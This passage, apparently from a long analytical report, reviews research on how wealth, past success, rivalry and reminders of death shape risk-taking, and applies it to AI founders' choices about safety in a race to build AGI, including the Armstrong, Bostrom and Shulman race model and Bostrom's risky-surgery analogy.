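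McGuire groups people who sold a company for a fortune with people whose last company failed, so these differences reflect experience more than success. She cites research by Paul Gompers and colleagues (2010), who found that a previous venture helped to predict a successful stock-market listing only if it had also ended in one. If so, successful founders have good reason to expect better odds than other people, and a larger second venture could be sound.

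Founders who succeed once may be more likely to succeed again because they were unusually skilled all along, rather than because the first success taught them anything. Comparisons of repeat founders with beginners also leave out people who retired after their first success, as someone who sells a company for $50 million can, so the repeat founders in them are those who still wanted to take the risk.

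Early employees can also get rich from a start-up, which makes them a useful comparison with founders. *Stock Market Wealth and Entrepreneurship* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and colleagues, 2024) cites ongoing work by Raj Chetty and colleagues, who find that early employees of companies that go public are more likely to start businesses afterwards. Wealth may be the reason, but they have also seen how a start-up works and met its investors.

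To isolate the effect of a successful sale, researchers would need to compare founders whose companies were equally promising but whose sales succeeded or fell through by chance. They would also need to know how likely the founders thought their next venture was to succeed, to distinguish a greater willingness to take risks from greater confidence in the venture.

### What sudden wealth does

Wealth is the easiest part of success to study separately, because chance sometimes makes people rich. Simple comparisons of rich and poor people are unreliable, as Erik Hurst and Annamaria Lusardi (2004) showed. They found that Americans who had received an inheritance were more likely to start a business, but so were those who would only receive one later. An inheritance they had not yet received is unlikely to explain this, so future heirs probably differ from other people in background or temperament.

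Chodorow-Reich and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using Norwegian records of individual shareholdings. More than half of the households that owned shares directly held only one or two stocks, so luck had a large effect on their wealth. The researchers compared people whose portfolios had looked similar in advance but produced different returns. A gain that increased a household's financial wealth by 20 percent raised the chance of starting a firm by about a tenth on average. The increase was about a fifth among people with moderate wealth and essentially zero among the wealthiest.

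People whose shares rose had not started more businesses before the rise. This makes selection an unlikely explanation, since bolder people would have been more likely to start firms in those years too.

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues argue that the stock wealth helped because many people who want to start a business cannot raise enough capital. Richer founders' firms were larger and more profitable, even after the researchers adjusted for weaker businesses that would not have been started without the extra wealth. Each additional krone of stock wealth led founders to put almost one more krone of their own money into the new firm.

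Some of these findings would also fit a change in risk attitude. Only gains affected the number of new firms, and founders put almost the whole gain into the business, much as the cushion model predicts. Greater tolerance for risk could also raise profits, since a cautious founder might keep a business too small. However, the founders sold shares to pay for their businesses, and turning a paper gain into cash should have weakened any house-money effect. The wealthiest, who already had enough capital, did not respond, which also favors the practical explanation.

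Lottery wins are even closer to a random experiment. *Liquidity Constraints, Cash Windfalls, and Entrepreneurship* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2023) compared 2,789 Taiwanese households that won more than NT$1.5 million (about US$50,000) in a single year with about 1.2 million households that won only small prizes. None owned a business three years before the win. A large prize raised the chance of owning one by 1.5 percentage points, more than doubling it. The effect appeared immediately, which suggests that some winners already had a plan and lacked only the money.

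The response was strongest among poorer households and stopped growing once the prize passed NT$30 million (about US$1 million), close to the average capital of an incorporated company in Taiwan. If winning had made people fonder of risk, we might expect much larger prizes to have a larger effect, although a change in attitude could also level off.

Huang and colleagues also looked at people who already owned a business, who are more like successful founders. A large prize raised their chance of starting another by 2 percentage points, again more than doubling it, but had little effect on whether they kept the existing one. Some prizes were winnings from a lottery that players bought tickets for, while others were closer to windfalls because they came from a lottery for shoppers who had kept their receipts. Comparing the two groups of winners could show whether having gambled for the money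 matters.

In Canada, the effect of a lottery win on business ownership depended on age. *The Opposing Effects of Wealth on Younger and Older Entrepreneurs* (d'Astous, Mikhed and colleagues, 2025) linked prizes of at least $1,000 to tax records. Winners aged 21 to 54 became more likely to own a business and to leave paid employment. Those aged 55 to 64 became less likely to own an incorporated business, and the businesses they kept had lower sales and were less likely to have employees. Many of the older winners were retiring. The same amount of money can let people take a risk or stop working, and which they choose is weak evidence of their attitude to risk.

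Lottery studies elsewhere have produced mixed results. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues cite Swedish research that found lower self-employment income after a win. They also cite a study of US tax records in which winners were more likely to report a small self-employment income, but no more likely to move into more substantial businesses.

### From new shop owners to billionaires

The evidence on wealth comes mostly from people far less wealthy than a leading AI founder. In Norway the effect disappeared among people who were merely wealthy, and in Taiwan it leveled off at about a million US dollars. d'Astous and colleagues counted every prize above $350,000 as $350,000, so their results can't show whether a multimillion-dollar prize has a different effect. If extra money matters because it pays the cost of starting a business, then another billion should make no difference to a billionaire's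 ability to start an ordinary one.

Wealth may still affect whether a billionaire can build AGI. In Taiwan, households started businesses in capital-intensive industries only after winning prizes of more than NT$30 million, so the amount of wealth needed depends on the project's cost. If competing in AGI costs billions, an earlier fortune could let a founder attempt a project they couldn't afford before. Success would then lead the founder to take a larger risk, but they might have taken the same risk years earlier if someone had provided the money.

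Very wealthy people may also judge a business by something other than profit. Hans Hvide and Jarle Møen (2010) found that among the wealthiest Norwegian founders, those with more wealth had less profitable start-ups. These founders may have been less careful, or may have cared more about independence or the project itself. People who can afford to lose money can pursue goals that investors would reject. For an AI founder, those goals might include curing disease or deciding how AGI is built.

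Acquisitions are in some ways closer to an AI founder's decision, because the people making them are already powerful and risk other people's money. Shareholders bear most of the cost of a bad deal. The chief executives that Billett and Qian studied seem to have imposed such costs while believing their deals were good, which is a more worrying parallel for AI than lottery winners opening businesses. But shareholders can sell their stock, and a board can dismiss the chief executive after a bad deal. Neither remedy would help if the loss were human extinction. It is also unclear whether confidence gained from profitable deals would carry over to a danger the founder has never faced.

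## Risk-taking against a rival

In a contest with a single prize, whoever is behind has a good reason to gamble, however they feel about losing. Suppose a player trails by 10 points before the last round, and the leader has already finished. A safe move adds 5 points. A risky move has a one-in-five chance of adding 20 points and otherwise adds nothing, so it is worth 4 points on average. The safe move cannot win the prize, so the player should take the risky one despite its lower average. A player who trails by 30 points cannot win with either move.

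The reflection effect predicts that people who are behind will gamble. They may also take more risk because a rival's win feels like a loss. Both reasons apply at once in most contests, so it is hard to tell them apart. Rivalry would be a more likely explanation if people took more risk against a rival than against another opponent when the prize, the odds and the score were the same. Linde and Sonnemans's lottery experiment suggests that being behind may not encourage risk at all without a prize for finishing first.

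### Weightlifters and fund managers

In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Lifters get three attempts at each of two lifts, and the best successful attempt at each counts towards the final score. They announce each weight before trying it. A heavier weight scores more, but each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1 percentage point.

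The same athlete announced at least 1.8 kg more when in sixth place than when in first, a difference of about half the usual increase between attempts. Announcements fell again below sixth place and returned to the leaders' level between eleventh and fifteenth. Selection can't explain the pattern, because Genakos and Pagliero compared each athlete's own announcements within a single competition.

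The prizes explain this pattern well. The biggest differences between neighboring ranks were between first and second place, where the gold medal is at stake, and between third and fourth, where any medal is. Lifters announced 1.2 kg more than usual when the athlete above them was close and the one below was far behind, and 1.2 kg less when the reverse was true. Missing a medal may well feel like a loss, but that alone would not explain why lifters far down the ranking were as cautious as the leaders.

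Weightlifters were also at least 10 percentage points less likely to lift a given weight when leading than when in sixth place, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to pressure. Leaders failed more often despite attempting lighter weights, so judging risk-taking by failures would wrongly suggest that they took more risks.

Fund managers compete for investors' money, and investors favor funds that have done better than others. Genakos and Pagliero cite two studies from the 1990s, by Brown, Harlow and Starks and by Chevalier and Ellison, which found that funds with relatively poor results at midyear went on to take more risk. In 2001, Jeffrey Busse found that the effect disappeared when he used daily returns instead of monthly ones, and he attributed the earlier result to a bias in the monthly measure of risk. Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele (2009) found that trailing managers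 raised their risk when they were unlikely to be fired and lowered it when poor results could easily get them fired. As with the weightlifters, the managers' choices seem to have depended more on what they stood to gain or lose than on being behind.

### Rivals in football and in the laboratory

*Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people take more risk against a long-standing rival than against other opponents. It first examined two decisions in every regular-season National Football League game from 2002 to 2010. After a touchdown, a team can kick for one extra point, which worked 98.6 percent of the time, or attempt a play worth two points, which worked 45.7 percent of the time. On fourth down, a team's last chance to complete a ten-yard advance, it can kick the ball or "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards. If that attempt fails,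 the opponent is well placed to score.

In matchups on a list of the league's ten greatest rivalries, teams tried for two points after an estimated 6.7 percent of touchdowns, compared with 4.9 percent in other games. They went for it on an estimated 13.0 percent of fourth downs, compared with 12.1 percent. These estimates account for the score, the time left, both teams' strength and whether they played in the same division. The risky plays were no more likely to work against rivals than against other teams.

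If all that counts is winning, the play with the best chance of winning is the same however much the win is worth. So even if beating a rival matters more to a coach, that does not justify a different play. The link between rivalry and risk therefore goes beyond the ordinary incentive to gamble when behind. It is fairly fragile, though, because it was not significant until To and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between teams and years. Games between rivals may also have differed from other games in ways the researchers did not measure.

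Their laboratory experiment avoids that problem. They recruited University of Arizona students who felt a strong rivalry with Arizona State University, and had each one play a card game against someone wearing either an Arizona State hat or a University of Colorado hat. The opponent was working for the researchers. In each of five rounds, players turned over cards from a set of 32 and could stop whenever they liked. Thirty of the cards were worth 10 points each, and either of the other two wiped out the round's score. Whoever scored more overall would win an extra dollar.

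The 68 students who faced a supposed Arizona State fan turned over an average of 81 cards in the four rounds used to measure risk-taking, or about 20 per round. The 69 who faced a Colorado fan averaged 69 cards, or about 17 per round (d = 0.68). Given the announced odds, stopping after 10 or 11 cards produces the highest average score. Planning to stop at 17 yields an average of about 36 points per round, and planning to stop at 20 yields about 27, so the extra risk lowered expected scores. The students played before their opponents did, so they were not reacting to being behind. The opponent's team affected neither the odds nor the prize, which makes this the clearest evidence that a rival can make people take risks they would otherwise refuse.

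To and colleagues conclude that rivalry encourages risk through excitement and a focus on gains. Students who had faced the rival scored higher on a questionnaire about pursuing gains and success, but no higher on one about avoiding losses, so fear of loss may not be the reason they took more risk. Their heart rates had also risen by about 8 beats per minute, compared with 3 in the other group. The questionnaire is weak evidence because students filled it in after the game, which the researchers had arranged for them to win, and beating a rival could have made them more optimistic. The researchers measured heart rates both before and during the game, so taking more risk may also have raised them.

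Competition alone does not seem to have the same effect. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson assigned 115 people to play the same kind of card game with or without a competitor, and found no average difference in risk-taking. If the effect depends on rivalry, an AI founder might gamble more against a company run by an old adversary than against an equally capable newcomer.

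### When a competitor wins an award

Awards from business magazines can also show how chief executives respond to a competitor's success. In *Ripple Effects of CEO Awards*, Shi, Zhang and Hoskisson (2017) compared acquisitions before and after such awards. They identified more than 200 winners and 1,450 non-winning chief executives of competing companies, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CEOs pursue more acquisitions when they don't win awards*.

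The executives who had not won made more acquisitions afterwards. *Failing To Win Awards Can Drive CEOs To Risky Decisions*, a summary from Rice Business, the business school where Zhang and Hoskisson worked, reports that the non-winners' acquisitions rose 8.2 percent more than those of a control group, and that the value of those acquisitions rose 70.9 percent more. The companies in the control group competed with the non-winners' firms but not with the winners'. In most cases, the researchers compared the four years before an award with the four years after it.

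The response was stronger among executives who had been likely to win an award. Investors also reacted less favorably to the later deals than to the same executives' earlier ones. Shi and colleagues argue that the executives were trying to regain status, since a large acquisition brings attention faster than better results do. Buying a company could not win back the award, so the ordinary incentive to gamble when behind explains little of this. But executives who had been likely to win probably also ran successful companies with money to spend, and a competitor's award may be a sign that the competitor has become more dangerous.

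*Competing with Superstars* (2016) gives a more favorable account. It reports that superstar executives' competitors took more risk after the awards, but that the competitors' operating results, innovation and share prices also improved. Share prices rose more at competitors whose executives had never won an award and at those whose executives had less secure positions. The extra risk may therefore have been worthwhile overall, even if some of the acquisitions were not.

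A competitor's award may most affect people who are already successful. Cho and Choi (2024) found in *Star CEOs* that executives took more risk after a competitor won an award, especially if their own company had been doing well compared with its targets. The reflection effect would predict the opposite if those targets were still their reference point, but the executives may have adopted the award winner as a higher target, which would make them bolder in March and Shapira's model. A cushion of earlier gains or better access to money could also explain the finding.

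### Enmity in an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

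Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ is 0.5, enmity is 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Both then choose a safety level of 0.25. If one team cut its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 52 percent. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, or 0.25, so the extra chance is worth 0.005. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now 1 percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which costs 0.005. The gain and the cost cancel, so neither team has a reason to change. In general, with two teams,

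s = μ / (2e), or 1 if that is less than the result

With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 75 percent. It falls to 50 percent if enmity is 0.5, and to zero if enmity is 0.25, because both teams then choose total safety. Even two teams with an enmity of 1 would be better off if both chose total safety, since each would have an expected value of 0.5 instead of 0.125. They can't reach that outcome by acting separately, because each would gain by cutting its precautions slightly if the other chose total safety.

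More competitors make the race more dangerous. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, safety drops from 0.5 to 0.2. The danger can also increase when teams know everyone's capability. In that case, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, so at the same enmity a team that is only 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2. Unlike leading weightlifters, a leader with a close rival in this model cannot be cautious without risking its lead.

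Armstrong and colleagues assume a level of enmity and do not explain where it comes from. A founder might think a rival would misuse a working AI, might want the profits, or might hate to lose, and all three would lead to the same choice in the model. Enmity does not include the fear that the rival will be careless, because it measures only how bad the rival's success would be.

The value function from prospect theory offers one way to test whether a founder's baseline could create enmity. Suppose both founders rate their own success at 100, the other's success at 50 and a disaster at 0. Counted as final outcomes, these ratings give an enmity of 0.5. Applying the 1992 value function, with plain probabilities and μ still at 0.5, gives these results:

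| What both founders treat as zero | Enmity | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline, final outcomes only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Their own success | 0.54 | 0.46 | 54% |
| The other founder's success | 0.31 | 0.81 | 19% |

A founder who counts on winning sees both the rival's success and a disaster as losses. Loss aversion increases the weight of both by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the choice. Enmity rises slightly because the value curve flattens as losses grow. With these ratings, then, seeing a rival's win as a loss adds little recklessness beyond what a plain calculation would produce. A founder who has already accepted that the rival will win sees only the disaster as a loss, and becomes much more careful.

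### Newer experiments and models of the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played companies in a technology race. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize, but a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. Depending on the group, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent for a winner who had always played Unsafe, and proportionally lower for one who had done so less often.

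The main predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, though more often when it was 10 percent. Their choices in a separate test of risk attitudes did not predict how they played. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. The clearest was that players copied each other. The odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so.

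The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

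Players who were behind also had a good reason to choose Unsafe, because it gave them a chance to catch up. The setback could affect only players who won or tied, so those who expected to lose had little to fear from it. In a real AI race, however, a disaster caused by one company could kill the people at every other company too. The experiment described the race the same way to everyone, so it didn't test whether loss framing matters. Researchers could test this by telling some players that they would lose the prize if the rival won and others that they would gain it by winning, while keeping the payments the same.

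Economic models can produce a dangerous race without any loss framing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Once the market passes a critical size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational for a company that expects someone else to build AGI if it holds back. Tan's *The Suicide Region* similarly models the race between the United States and China as a preemption game, in which each side may move early to keep the other from getting there first. Tan uses this model to explain why both countries are speeding up AI investment although both acknowledge that it could end in catastrophe.

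Elon Musk's fear of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg's fear of being late could reflect a belief that others will build AGI anyway, enmity, or the excitement of competing with a rival. A founder who races only because others will build AGI anyway would probably slow down if they verifiably did the same. A founder with strong enmity would probably still want to win, but would worry less about a rival with similar values. A founder driven by personal rivalry would probably take more reckless risks against a particular person than against a stranger with the same plans and the same chance of winning.

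## How illness and reminders of death change risky choices

People with advanced cancer sometimes have to choose between a treatment that offers a fairly predictable amount of time and one that may give them years or only a few months. Death is a near and likely loss for them, and gambling on the second treatment may postpone it.

### Hopeful gambles

Darius Lakdawalla and colleagues asked 150 patients undergoing cancer treatment to choose between a certain survival time and a gamble on living longer, and 77 percent gambled, as Healio's *Survey* (2012) reports. Some patients imagined having advanced melanoma and chose between living two years for certain and a treatment with the same average survival but a 20 percent chance of at least four and a half years. Seven in ten took the gamble. Others imagined having breast cancer, and 83 percent of them gave up a certain year and a half for a 10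 percent chance of four years or more.

The gambles were milder than they may sound. If the lucky melanoma patients live exactly four and a half years, the rest must live about 16 months on average, which is about seven months less than if they had not gambled. If the lucky breast cancer patients live exactly four years, the rest must live about 15 months on average, or about three months less. *Innovation in Cost Cutting Measures* (2026), from the USC Schaeffer Center, where Lakdawalla works, describes the choice as an even chance of three more years or none, which would be much harsher.

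Prospect theory can explain these choices without assuming that illness changes anyone's attitude to risk, because people generally give too much weight to a small chance of a large win. If a breast cancer patient counts every month of survival as a gain over immediate death, the gamble is worth about 12 percent more than the certain year and a half under the 1992 formulas. If the patient instead counts from a normal life of 30 more years, both options are heavy losses, but the gamble is still the better one. The survey therefore can't show which baseline the patients used.

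A choice between two years of life for certain and an even chance of four years or immediate death could show which reference point a patient uses. A patient who compares the outcomes with immediate death should take the two years, while one who still compares them with the 30 years they had expected to live should gamble.

Rasiel, Weinfurt and Schulman (2005), in *Can Prospect Theory Explain Risk-Seeking Behavior by Terminally Ill Patients?*, argue that patients' reference points may take time to adjust after a new diagnosis. If so, patients should take the most risk soon after the diagnosis and grow more cautious as they get used to it. The little evidence available doesn't show this. *Treatment decisions in advanced ovarian cancer* reports that Slevin and colleagues (1988) asked 106 patients about to start chemotherapy what benefit would make intensive treatment worthwhile. A 1 percent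 chance of cure was enough for 53 percent of them, and their answers had not changed significantly three months after treatment. Hauber, Penrod and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Hope*, surveyed 200 people with lung cancer and found no significant difference between those with recent and older diagnoses. Either reference points adjust very slowly, or this delay isn't the main reason patients gamble.

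Patients also turn down some gambles. In *Quantifying Value of Hope*, Reed, Yang and colleagues found that 200 people with current or past cancer valued a 5 or 10 percent chance of surviving ten years, with the 10 percent chance valued at about $12,400. The participants disliked a 20 percent chance when it came with an 80 percent chance of shorter survival.

Hong, Bae and Yu (2025), in *The Value of Hope in Cancer Care*, offered 426 South Korean patients several alternatives to living for exactly two years, all with the same average survival. The patients liked a treatment with a 10 percent chance of ten years and a 10 percent chance of one year, although the remaining 80 percent would live only about 13 months. They rejected one with a 10 percent chance of five years and a 10 percent chance of three months, although most would live about 22 months. The best and worst outcomes of the rejected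 treatment were both shorter, so the chance of living only three months may not have been the only reason they rejected it. But the pattern fits the idea that people insist on some minimum before they try for more.

Bristol-Myers Squibb, which makes cancer drugs, paid for Lakdawalla's survey and employed two of the four people who wrote Hauber's. Diane Meier, a palliative care specialist, told Healio that the funding made the conclusions suspect and that the survey ignored quality of life. She also said that properly informed patients rarely choose such gambles. The surveys by Reed and Hong did include health status and cost, and patients still valued a small chance of long survival.

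Her point about information is harder to answer because patients outside a survey may believe something different from what their doctors tell them. *Nothing to lose* reports interviews with people who joined drug trials knowing that their cancer was incurable, yet hoped the trial drug might cure it. Someone with that hope may accept a risky drug without having a greater taste for risk.

### Patients, doctors and healthy people

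Bold and cautious people fall ill at roughly the same rate, so a difference in risk-taking between patients and others is less likely to be a selection effect than a difference between founders and others. The surveys still involve some selection, since Lakdawalla's patients were all undergoing treatment, which excludes anyone who had refused it.

In *Patient Versus Physician Valuation of Durable Survival Gains*, Shafrin, Schwartz and colleagues found that 65.5 percent of lung cancer patients preferred a treatment with variable survival to one with fixed survival, compared with 40.8 percent of physicians. In the survey by Hauber and colleagues, 102 oncologists cared more about adding six months to the typical patient's survival than about adding 34 months for the luckiest patients. The patients surveyed cared less than half as much about the six months as about the 34. These patients' average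 age was 47, which is young for lung cancer.

These gaps have several possible causes. The oncologists were not ill, but they also knew more about how treatments turn out, and Hauber's were recommending a treatment for someone else. Krammer and Heinzerling (2014), in *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment*, avoided some of this by asking 30 melanoma patients, 30 healthy people and 30 physicians to imagine themselves with advanced melanoma:

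| Choice | Patients | Healthy people | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept treatment for a 1% chance of longer survival | 24% | 10% | 7% |
| Prefer 16 weeks with moderate side effects to 8 weeks with mild ones | 44% | 26% | 17% |
| Would accept any side effects for longer survival | 38% | 17% | 3% |
| Prefer 3 months with chemotherapy and mild side effects to 3 months without symptoms | almost a third | 4% | 10% |

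With groups of 30, one person's answer changes a figure by more than 3 percentage points, but patients were the most willing to accept treatment in every row. The last row is the most informative because chemotherapy there offers no chance of extra time, so a taste for risk can't explain why patients chose it. They may have valued fighting the disease for its own sake, or not quite believed that the treatment was useless. Either could also explain some of their apparent willingness to take risks in the other rows.

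Hong and colleagues compared larger groups. Patients would pay about $12,400 for the treatment with a 10 percent chance of ten years, compared with about $6,000 among 2,048 members of the public with no experience of cancer. Illness seems to strengthen a preference that healthy people already have.

### Life-years as gains and losses

The reflection effect makes people gamble to avoid likely losses of money. Experiments with even odds test more cleanly whether it extends to years of life. In *Prospect theory in the health domain*, Attema, Brouwer and L'haridon (2013) asked 80 business students in Rotterdam to imagine having exactly 30 more years in full health. In one part, they chose between a drug that would add a fixed number of years and one with an even chance of adding more or fewer. In the other part, a disease forced them to choose between a drug that would shorten their lives by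 a fixed number of years and one with an even chance of shortening them by more or less.

The students were cautious about both. When they stood to lose years, 52 percent of their answers were cautious, 42 percent were roughly neutral and 6 percent were risk-seeking. No student was risk-seeking overall. Loss aversion was also weak (L = 1.18).

Attema and colleagues suggest that losing years of life may resemble financial ruin, which also makes people cautious. Another possible reason for the caution is that people care less about the distant future. Someone with 30 years left who loses ten of them loses years 21 to 30, and losing ten more takes away years 11 to 20. If that person discounts the future by 3 percent a year, the second ten years are worth about a third more than the first ten. Each further loss then hurts more, whereas prospect theory assumes that each further loss of money hurts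 less. Attema and colleagues doubted that discounting fully explained the caution, because it should also have bent the curve for gains, which was almost straight.

Later experiments with students at the same university gave different results. In *QALYs without bias?*, 97 students judged gains and losses relative to living to 70 in perfect health. Their median curve had the classic shape, with each further year lost mattering less than the one before, and their loss aversion (L) was 2. *A QALY loss is a QALY loss is a QALY loss* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2018) found almost straight curves for both gains and losses among 104 students, with L again about 2 whether the imagined years were healthy or not. Loss aversion for life-years therefore seems fairly well established, but it is less clear that people gamble to avoid losing years.

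Poor health may encourage gambling for a different reason. Mulligan, Baid and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Preferences Over Health*, asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between treatments that would fix their health for a year at some level between 20 and 100, where 100 is perfect and 0 is as bad as being dead. They fitted the answers of 747 people with this curve:

W(q) = 1 − exp(−b × q^a)

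Here q is health divided by 100, W(q) is how good that state seems, a is 2.18 and b is 2.62. The curve rises slowly from the worst states, steepens and then flattens near perfect health. On this curve, an even chance of a health level of 20 or 40 is as good as a certain 31, slightly above the gamble's average of 30. An even chance of 80 or 100 is as good as a certain 88, below the gamble's average of 90. People switched from risk-seeking to caution at a health level of 48.5.

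Mulligan and colleagues also randomly varied whether some questions described the outcomes as gains from very poor health or as losses from perfect health, and this made no detectable difference to the curve. The respondents gambled because the outcomes were bad, regardless of how they were described, which looks more like a judgment about values than a framing effect. A chance of a large improvement can be worth the risk if a small one would still leave a person miserable.

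### Chief executives after a death on the board

Most healthy people think about their own death only when something reminds them of it, such as the death of a colleague. Psychologists call this heightened awareness of death mortality salience. Terror management theory predicts that reminders of death make people cling to whatever their culture admires, which for an American chief executive might mean wealth, fame and a larger company. Posttraumatic growth theory predicts that people will instead reconsider their priorities and care less about such things.

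Shi, Hoskisson and Zhang (2017), in *Independent director death and CEO acquisitiveness*, tested these predictions on large US companies where an independent director, a board member with no job at the company, had died. Chief executives bought fewer companies after the death, especially large ones, as the second theory predicts. According to Rice Business' *You Can't Take It With You*, the study covered 296 deaths between 2002 and 2012, and the effect was stronger when the death was sudden. The same researchers also found that chief executives bought more companies after a competitor won an award.

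A board that has lost a member might also be too disrupted to approve a large purchase. To limit this problem, Shi and colleagues excluded the deaths of executives and independent board chairs. They also found that chief executives made few acquisitions at their own company after a director died on another board where they served. Their own company had not lost anyone, so a personal reaction is the more likely explanation.

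A colleague's death gives chief executives no information about whether a deal will succeed, so changed beliefs about the deal are unlikely to explain why they pass up more deals afterwards. The death may have made them more averse to risk. But large acquisitions also tend to raise an executive's pay and status, and an executive who now cares less about those and wants a quieter life would pass up more deals even with the same attitude to risk.

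*That Could Have Been Me*, a study of corporate spending by Chen, Crossland and Huang, supports this reading. The researchers found that companies behaved more responsibly after a director died, particularly if the death was sudden or the director had joined during the chief executive's tenure. According to Chen's article in INSEAD Knowledge, *When Awareness of Death Improves Corporate Prosocial Behaviour*, they began with 755 deaths between 1990 and 2013 and could match 89 companies with similar ones that had lost no director. They compared social responsibility scores, which subtract a company's recorded faults from its recorded strengths, for four years before and after the death. The scores of companies that had lost a director rose by 0.372 relative to the matched companies, or 57 percent of the average score.

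Most of the improvement came from treatment of employees, workforce diversity, and product quality and safety, with much less from community relations, human rights and the environment. Thinking about death seems to have made these chief executives more generous mainly to people close to the company. If an AI founder responded the same way, the benefit might not reach the strangers who would die in an AI catastrophe.

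### Growing up near a disaster

Seeing death up close may affect people differently if they come through it unharmed. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving*, studied 1,508 US-born chief executives of large companies between 1992 and 2012. For each executive, they counted the deaths from earthquakes, floods, storms and other natural disasters in the executive's birth county when he or she was between 5 and 15, and divided by the county's population.

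Executives from counties with a moderate number of deaths took more risk than those from counties with none. Their companies had a 3.4 percent higher leverage ratio, a measure of reliance on debt. They also held less cash, made more acquisitions and were more likely to go bankrupt. Executives from counties with extreme numbers of deaths did the reverse, and their companies' leverage ratio was 3.7 percent lower than for executives from counties with no deaths.

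Investors reacted worse to acquisitions by the moderate group, which suggests that the group's extra risk-taking was not just good judgment. Bernile and colleagues also controlled for each county's disaster deaths since 1900, so the results don't merely reflect growing up in a dangerous place. Their measure is crude, since a child may have moved away or lived far from the disaster. Boards that wanted a bolder leader may also have chosen these executives for their temperament, which would exaggerate the executives' own effect on their companies.

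Bernile and colleagues conclude that experiencing disasters without extreme consequences makes people less sensitive to risk, while witnessing extreme consequences makes them more cautious. This resembles the reinforcement effect found in the laboratory, and an AI founder who has seen several alarms pass without disaster may also have become less sensitive to risk. Nobody alive has seen an AI catastrophe large enough to have the opposite effect.

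### A reminder or a remedy

A colleague's death can change what a chief executive wants from the years they have, and a large acquisition loses some of its appeal. No business decision would lengthen the executive's own life, whereas a patient choosing a treatment may be able to delay death by taking a risk, when the safe option still means dying within a year or two.

A founder who expects AI to cure aging is more like the patient, and Bostrom's comparison of AGI with risky surgery depends on this similarity. A reminder of death could affect such a founder in the opposite way from usual. After a friend's funeral, an ordinary executive might lose interest in the next deal, while this founder might want to work faster. The studies of directors' deaths can't test this, because few of the executives in them could have thought their company would save their lives.

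The founder still differs from the patient in ways that matter for the choice:

| | Cancer patient | Chief executive after a colleague's death | Founder who expects AI to cure aging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own death expected | Within months or years | At no particular time | Usually in decades |
| Could the risky choice postpone it? | Yes | No | The founder thinks so |
| Odds | Given in the survey | Uncertain | Unknown and disputed |
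| Who bears the risk | Mainly the patient | Mainly shareholders | Everyone |

Lakdawalla's patients stood to lose a few months if the gamble failed. A healthy 45-year-old founder might have 35 years left and would lose all of them in a catastrophe. In that respect the founder is more like Attema's students, who imagined 30 good years ahead and were mostly cautious or neutral. But the students could gain at most 20 years, while a founder may be hoping for centuries. Their choices also never included immediate death, which Attema and colleagues left out because it had distorted answers in earlier studies. Mulligan and colleagues set their lowest health level at 20 for a similar reason. These experiments therefore provide very little evidence about gambles in which one outcome is immediate death.

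Patients also gamble mainly with their own lives, and their answers change when they consider other people. Krammer and Heinzerling asked their melanoma patients to choose between €100,000 in cash and a new drug with severe side effects and a small chance of benefit, and 68 percent chose the drug. When asked how society should spend its money, only 21 percent favored the drug.

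## The argument that death from aging is the baseline for AI decisions

Bostrom compares AGI to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success would bring many years of better health. By this comparison, even healthy people have much the same reason to gamble as a cancer patient with a year or two to live, because everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes.

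About 170,000 people already die every day of disease, aging and other causes. Bostrom argues that the decision about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, should be judged against this baseline, and he thinks the usual comparison with Russian roulette is less apt. He also applies the argument to AGI and does not draw a sharp line between the two.

The analysis counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might be born later. Much of Bostrom's earlier work took the impersonal view and so made preventing human extinction a priority, but he left an impersonal analysis of superintelligence for another time.

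### Forty years against 1,400

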